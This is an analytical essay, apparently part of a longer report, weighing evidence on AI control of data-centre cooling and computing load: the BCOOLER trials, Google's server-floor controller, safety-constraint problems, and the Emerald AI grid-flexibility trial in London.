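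These mistakes matter to anyone deciding whether to copy the cooling system, though they don't make it less safe. A risk that seems worth taking to save 15 percent of a company's electricity may not be worth taking to save 1.6 percent.

The best argument in Google's favour is that it trusted the system with its own servers and was still discussing it publicly in 2025. A company would probably stop using cooling software that had knocked out a server hall. That is decent evidence against disasters, but little evidence about near misses, which another operator would most need to study. The AI Act may not expose near misses either. It will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but an override or failover that works as intended would not normally count as one.

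## What later trials show about safety, savings and transfer

Google has not published a test that alternated its AI with the old rules at the same data centre. DeepMind, Google and Trane did run such a test on BCOOLER, whose core algorithm is similar to that of the data-centre system. Their results are the best available check on the claims about that system.

### Savings in a controlled comparison

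One of the two facilities was a university chiller plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the plant. That left roughly 1,000 hours of data for each controller at each site.

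Weather and demand still varied from day to day, so the researchers grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers within each group, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for AI, so savings measured against a typical plant would probably be larger. The season may have helped BCOOLER, though. Both trials ran between the warm and cool parts of the year, and the software saved most in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to capacity, which left the software fewer options. Luo and colleagues thought the varied weather made the results more likely to hold all year, but a building with a long, hot summer might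 well save less. The developers also fixed software during the trials, so the figures describe BCOOLER with engineers still working on it.

These results cannot be compared directly with the 30 percent that Google reported for direct control, because the baselines differ. Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with recently tuned rules on alternate days, while Gamble and Gao compared Google's AI with past performance. The difference in units does not affect the comparison, since for the same amount of cooling, a 10 percent cut in energy is also a 10 percent cut in kW/ton.

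Savings measured against a plant's past performance include any other improvements made in the meantime. For example, dirt and mineral deposits slowly make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning its heat exchanger reverses this at once. Suppose a plant used to need 0.50 kW/ton, cleaning and better rules reduce that to 0.44, and an AI then reduces it to 0.39. The AI has saved 11 percent, but a comparison with the original figure gives 22 percent. There is no evidence that this happened at Google, but its published method can't rule it out.

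By July 2018, Google's AI had also been through a whole winter but not a whole summer, which would have raised its average savings if Google's plants behave like the ones in the BCOOLER trials. BCOOLER's job was harder too, because demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people in it, while demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady. The savings of 9 and 13 percent are therefore not evidence that Google exaggerated, but they do suggest that the owner of a well-tuned plant should expect savings closer to 10 percent than to 30. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) similarly warns operators that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what their own facilities can achieve.

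The server-floor controller that Google described in 2018 shows how much results can depend on the measure used. It sets the fans and water valves in the units that blow cold air towards the servers. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues compared one day of their controller with a week of the existing ones, using only readings where temperature and pressure were close to target. The figures below are in the units of the formula that the new controller tried to minimise, which combined fan power and water use.

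| Conditions | Existing controllers | New controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler water, lower server load | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Warmer water, lower server load | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Cooler water, higher server load | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Warmer water, higher server load | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |

Across all conditions, the new controller lowered the formula's value by 18 percent, but spending by only 6 percent. The saving rose to about 9 percent when the software directly regulated the air reaching the servers instead of the air leaving the cooling units. Unlike BCOOLER, this controller did best at high load, and the old controllers were cheaper when the load was low and the water was cool. One day is very little data, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

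### Whether the limits held

The program could guarantee in advance that BCOOLER would meet its 59 action constraints, so the real test was whether it met the 24 observation constraints. It met these most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. This is good evidence that handing control to the AI didn't make violations much more common. But the published rates are averages over one of the two trials, so they don't distinguish many brief violations from a few long ones.

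Violating limits no more often than the rule-based controls is also weak evidence of safety when the limits are wrong. Some limits were so tight that both BCOOLER and the rule-based controls violated them, and Luo and colleagues had to work with Trane to correct them. Facility managers had never before needed to write down their constraints so exactly.

Some constraints were complicated. One set an upper limit on a temperature, and that limit appears to follow a sliding scale. In a made-up example, the target might fall from 50°F to 42°F as an outdoor reading rises from 60°F to 80°F. The limit would always be 3°F above the target, but never above some fixed maximum. At an outdoor reading of 70°F, the target would be 46°F and the limit 49°F. The formula has six quantities besides the temperature it limits, and a mistake in any of them could produce a wrong limit that still looks plausible.

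Other limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted setting. The engineers found more problems by comparing its decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, BCOOLER's constraints had stopped it from choosing the same setting as that controller, so the engineers relaxed them. This was reasonable because the plant was already being run that way. But the comparison is much better at finding limits that are too tight than limits that are missing. If a limit is missing, BCOOLER may choose a setting that the rule-based controller never uses, but it may also do that when it has found a new way to save energy.

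Luo and colleagues also found sensors whose units differed from those in the written constraints. A limit of 45, meant in Fahrenheit, would be useless with a sensor that reports in Celsius, because chilled water never gets near 45°C. Two layers of verification wouldn't catch the error if both used the wrong units.

### The 47°F setpoint

In the trials, BCOOLER also stayed within a limit in a way its engineers hadn't planned. The water supplied to the building had to measure 45°F or lower at a master sensor. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint, and this sensor read 2°F higher than the master. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that the master sensor measured at 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned the difference from the data and chose a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F.

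Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the evidence they had supports that. Chillers generally use less energy to produce warmer water, and a fixed rule would have kept overcooling the water until somebody recalibrated the sensor. BCOOLER violated no constraint, because the 45°F limit applied to the master sensor.

But the two readings alone can't establish which sensor is wrong. If the chiller's sensor was accurate and the master read 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F, and no check that used the master sensor would have caught it. A setpoint of 45°F would have been safe either way, since the water would have been at 43°F or 45°F. By correcting for the difference, BCOOLER saved energy but also removed an accidental safety margin.

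Recalibrating the chillers' sensors creates another risk. Luo and colleagues show a case in which the readings jumped afterwards. If BCOOLER had already learned to add 2°F, its 47°F setpoint would then produce water at 47°F until the networks, which retrain daily, adjusted to the new readings. Monitoring should help, because an accurate master sensor would show the violation, and AI control would end if the violation was large enough.

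In a commercial building, water that is 2°F too warm is mainly a comfort problem. At a plant where the same error would do more harm, an engineer could also cap the chiller's setpoint at 45°F, using more energy to avoid relying on one sensor.

### What it took to reuse the method

Luo and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm at both sites, which supports DeepMind's early claim that its methods were general. They also concluded that no off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning algorithm would have worked without major changes, and many of the changes they made required expert knowledge of cooling.

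The most serious problem was that the predictions of early versions of the model didn't depend on the AI's actions. The old rules had produced the same settings again and again, so the networks could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone. Their average errors looked fine, but the predictions stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of chillers in the input.

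A model that ignores the settings is useless for choosing them, and it is also a safety problem. If it predicts the same water temperature whatever the AI does, the safety filter can't distinguish risky settings from safe ones. The ensemble may not reveal the problem either, because ten networks that all ignore the settings can agree closely.

The researchers detected the problem with tests based on what engineers already knew. For example, they took a real situation, changed a chiller's setpoint by half a degree, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right amount. They built up a few dozen of these tests and made the combined score the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 available sensor readings to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes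 increased the ordinary prediction error.

Even then, the model couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by training it only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from periods when the rules were.

Lazic and colleagues had a similar problem on the server floor. They trained one model on a week of data from the existing controllers and another on three hours of deliberate experiments. The first model led to costs about 7 percent higher than the second. In the experiments, they made small random changes to fans and valves, within a range that past operation suggested was safe.

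These results complicate Google's staged approach. When the software only gives advice, operators can check its judgement before it controls anything, but if they accept only familiar settings, it may never get the data it needs. Someone therefore has to allow experiments on the working plant, which is easy to justify for a fan speed but much harder where one bad experiment could do serious damage.

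BCOOLER also relied on hand-written rules for one of the most important decisions, how many chillers to run. The chillers couldn't turn on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision required a forecast two hours ahead, and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The model chose most of the other settings. BCOOLER didn't control the order in which the chillers took turns, since that required planning over weeks.

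The second site was easier in at least one respect, because the team had a checklist of data problems from the first. But Luo and colleagues wrote that large-scale use would require installing the system at new facilities without significant engineering work at each, which they listed as future work.

The server-floor controller needed much less preparation. Lazic and colleagues' model initially predicted no change at all, but after a few hours of experiments it could control a large floor. Setting up the usual controls takes weeks. The model learned quickly because it used simple linear equations instead of neural networks, and because the floor had dozens of similar cooling units in a regular layout, so it could apply what it learned from one unit to the others. A chiller plant has a few large machines that affect each other in complicated ways, and a power grid is even more varied.

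### Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts BCOOLER as confirmed reinforcement learning, but only as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed. Yet the BCOOLER paper comes close to being the public primary source that the survey calls for. Luo and colleagues write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, so Google's system is probably also reinforcement learning in their sense. The survey's caution is still defensible, because "similar" could cover a system that predicts and chooses in the same way but never experiments.

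Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Lazic and colleagues call their controller "model-predictive control" in their paper's title and reinforcement learning in the text. Knowing how often Google's system tries settings in order to learn from them would be more useful for judging the precedent, but Google hasn't said.

### The London trial and other recent deployments

The most relevant recent trial used AI to control a data centre's computing load instead of its cooling. In December 2025, Emerald AI's software adjusted the power use of 96 Nvidia processors at a London data centre run by the cloud company Nebius, in response to signals from National Grid and EPRI, an electricity research institute. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes 22 events over five days, some without warning. It reports that the software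 met all of the more than 200 power targets in these events.

In one test, modelled on the British power failure of August 2019, the software cut the cluster's power by 30 percent within 40 seconds. In another, it held a 10 percent cut for ten hours while the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal speed. It did this by limiting the processors' power and by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. Adshead reports in *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* that Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said jobs can also move to another data centre.

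This is direct control, and fast enough to be useful in some grid emergencies. It also had many of the cooling system's advantages. The software chose from a short list of actions, and a mistake would probably have delayed a job. Emerald AI and Nebius selected representative training runs as the jobs, so the trial didn't test the software on paying customers' work.

The cluster used only about 130 kilowatts, so a 30 percent cut freed 39 kilowatts. It would take about 35,000 such clusters to replace the 1.38 gigawatts that Britain lost in 2019. According to the white paper, the trial was a pilot, and heat management is expected to become more complicated at larger sites. The partners' next project is a data centre of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia.

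The accounts of the trial also come from organisations with a stake in it. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* discloses that Emerald AI is in the portfolio of National Grid's investment arm. It also reports more than 200 simulated grid events, whereas the white paper reports 22 events and more than 200 targets. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result, but the higher event count makes the trial sound more extensive than it was.

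People at National Grid and EPRI decided when to ask for a cut, and the AI decided how one customer would deliver it. The trial therefore supports using AI to make large electricity users more flexible, but not putting it in charge of the grid. Google is also pursuing this kind of flexibility. It had signed agreements with utilities for 1 gigawatt of adjustable demand by early 2026, according to *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026).

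The cooling work has also spread beyond Google. Jim Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells AI agents for data centres. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* quotes the chief technology officer of Aligned Data Centers, another operator. This is evidence that other companies are interested, but a customer's endorsement can't replace a trial with alternating days.

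### Whether Google's system is still running

In 2016 Google was using the recommendation system on a double-digit percentage of its servers and planned to extend it to all its data centres in 2017, according to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*. In 2018 Gamble and Gao said only that direct control was operating in "multiple" data centres.

In the clearest recent statement, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told Fortune (2025) that the control systems monitoring heat in Google's data centres are "all governed by our AI platform". This suggests that AI now has a role in cooling throughout the company. But Kurian didn't name the 2018 system or make clear whether the AI controls the equipment directly in every data centre.

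Google's own publications are less helpful. *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* dates the company's use of machine learning to "automatically optimize cooling" to 2014, when the software only made forecasts. Vahdat and colleagues' April 2026 discussion of data-centre efficiency doesn't mention AI-controlled cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a deployment across Google's global fleet from 2016, but it misreports the 15 percent cut in PUE overhead as a 15 percent improvement in PUE, so it isn't a reliable guide.

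The efficiency figures are also inconclusive. Google's average PUE was 1.12 in 2013, and the company's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports 1.09 for 2025, so the overhead fell by a quarter. A 15 percent cut in overhead at every site would have brought PUE down to about 1.10. AI cooling could therefore account for more than half of the improvement, but newer buildings and equipment could account for all of it. Kurian's statement is better evidence and makes it likely that some version of the system is still running.
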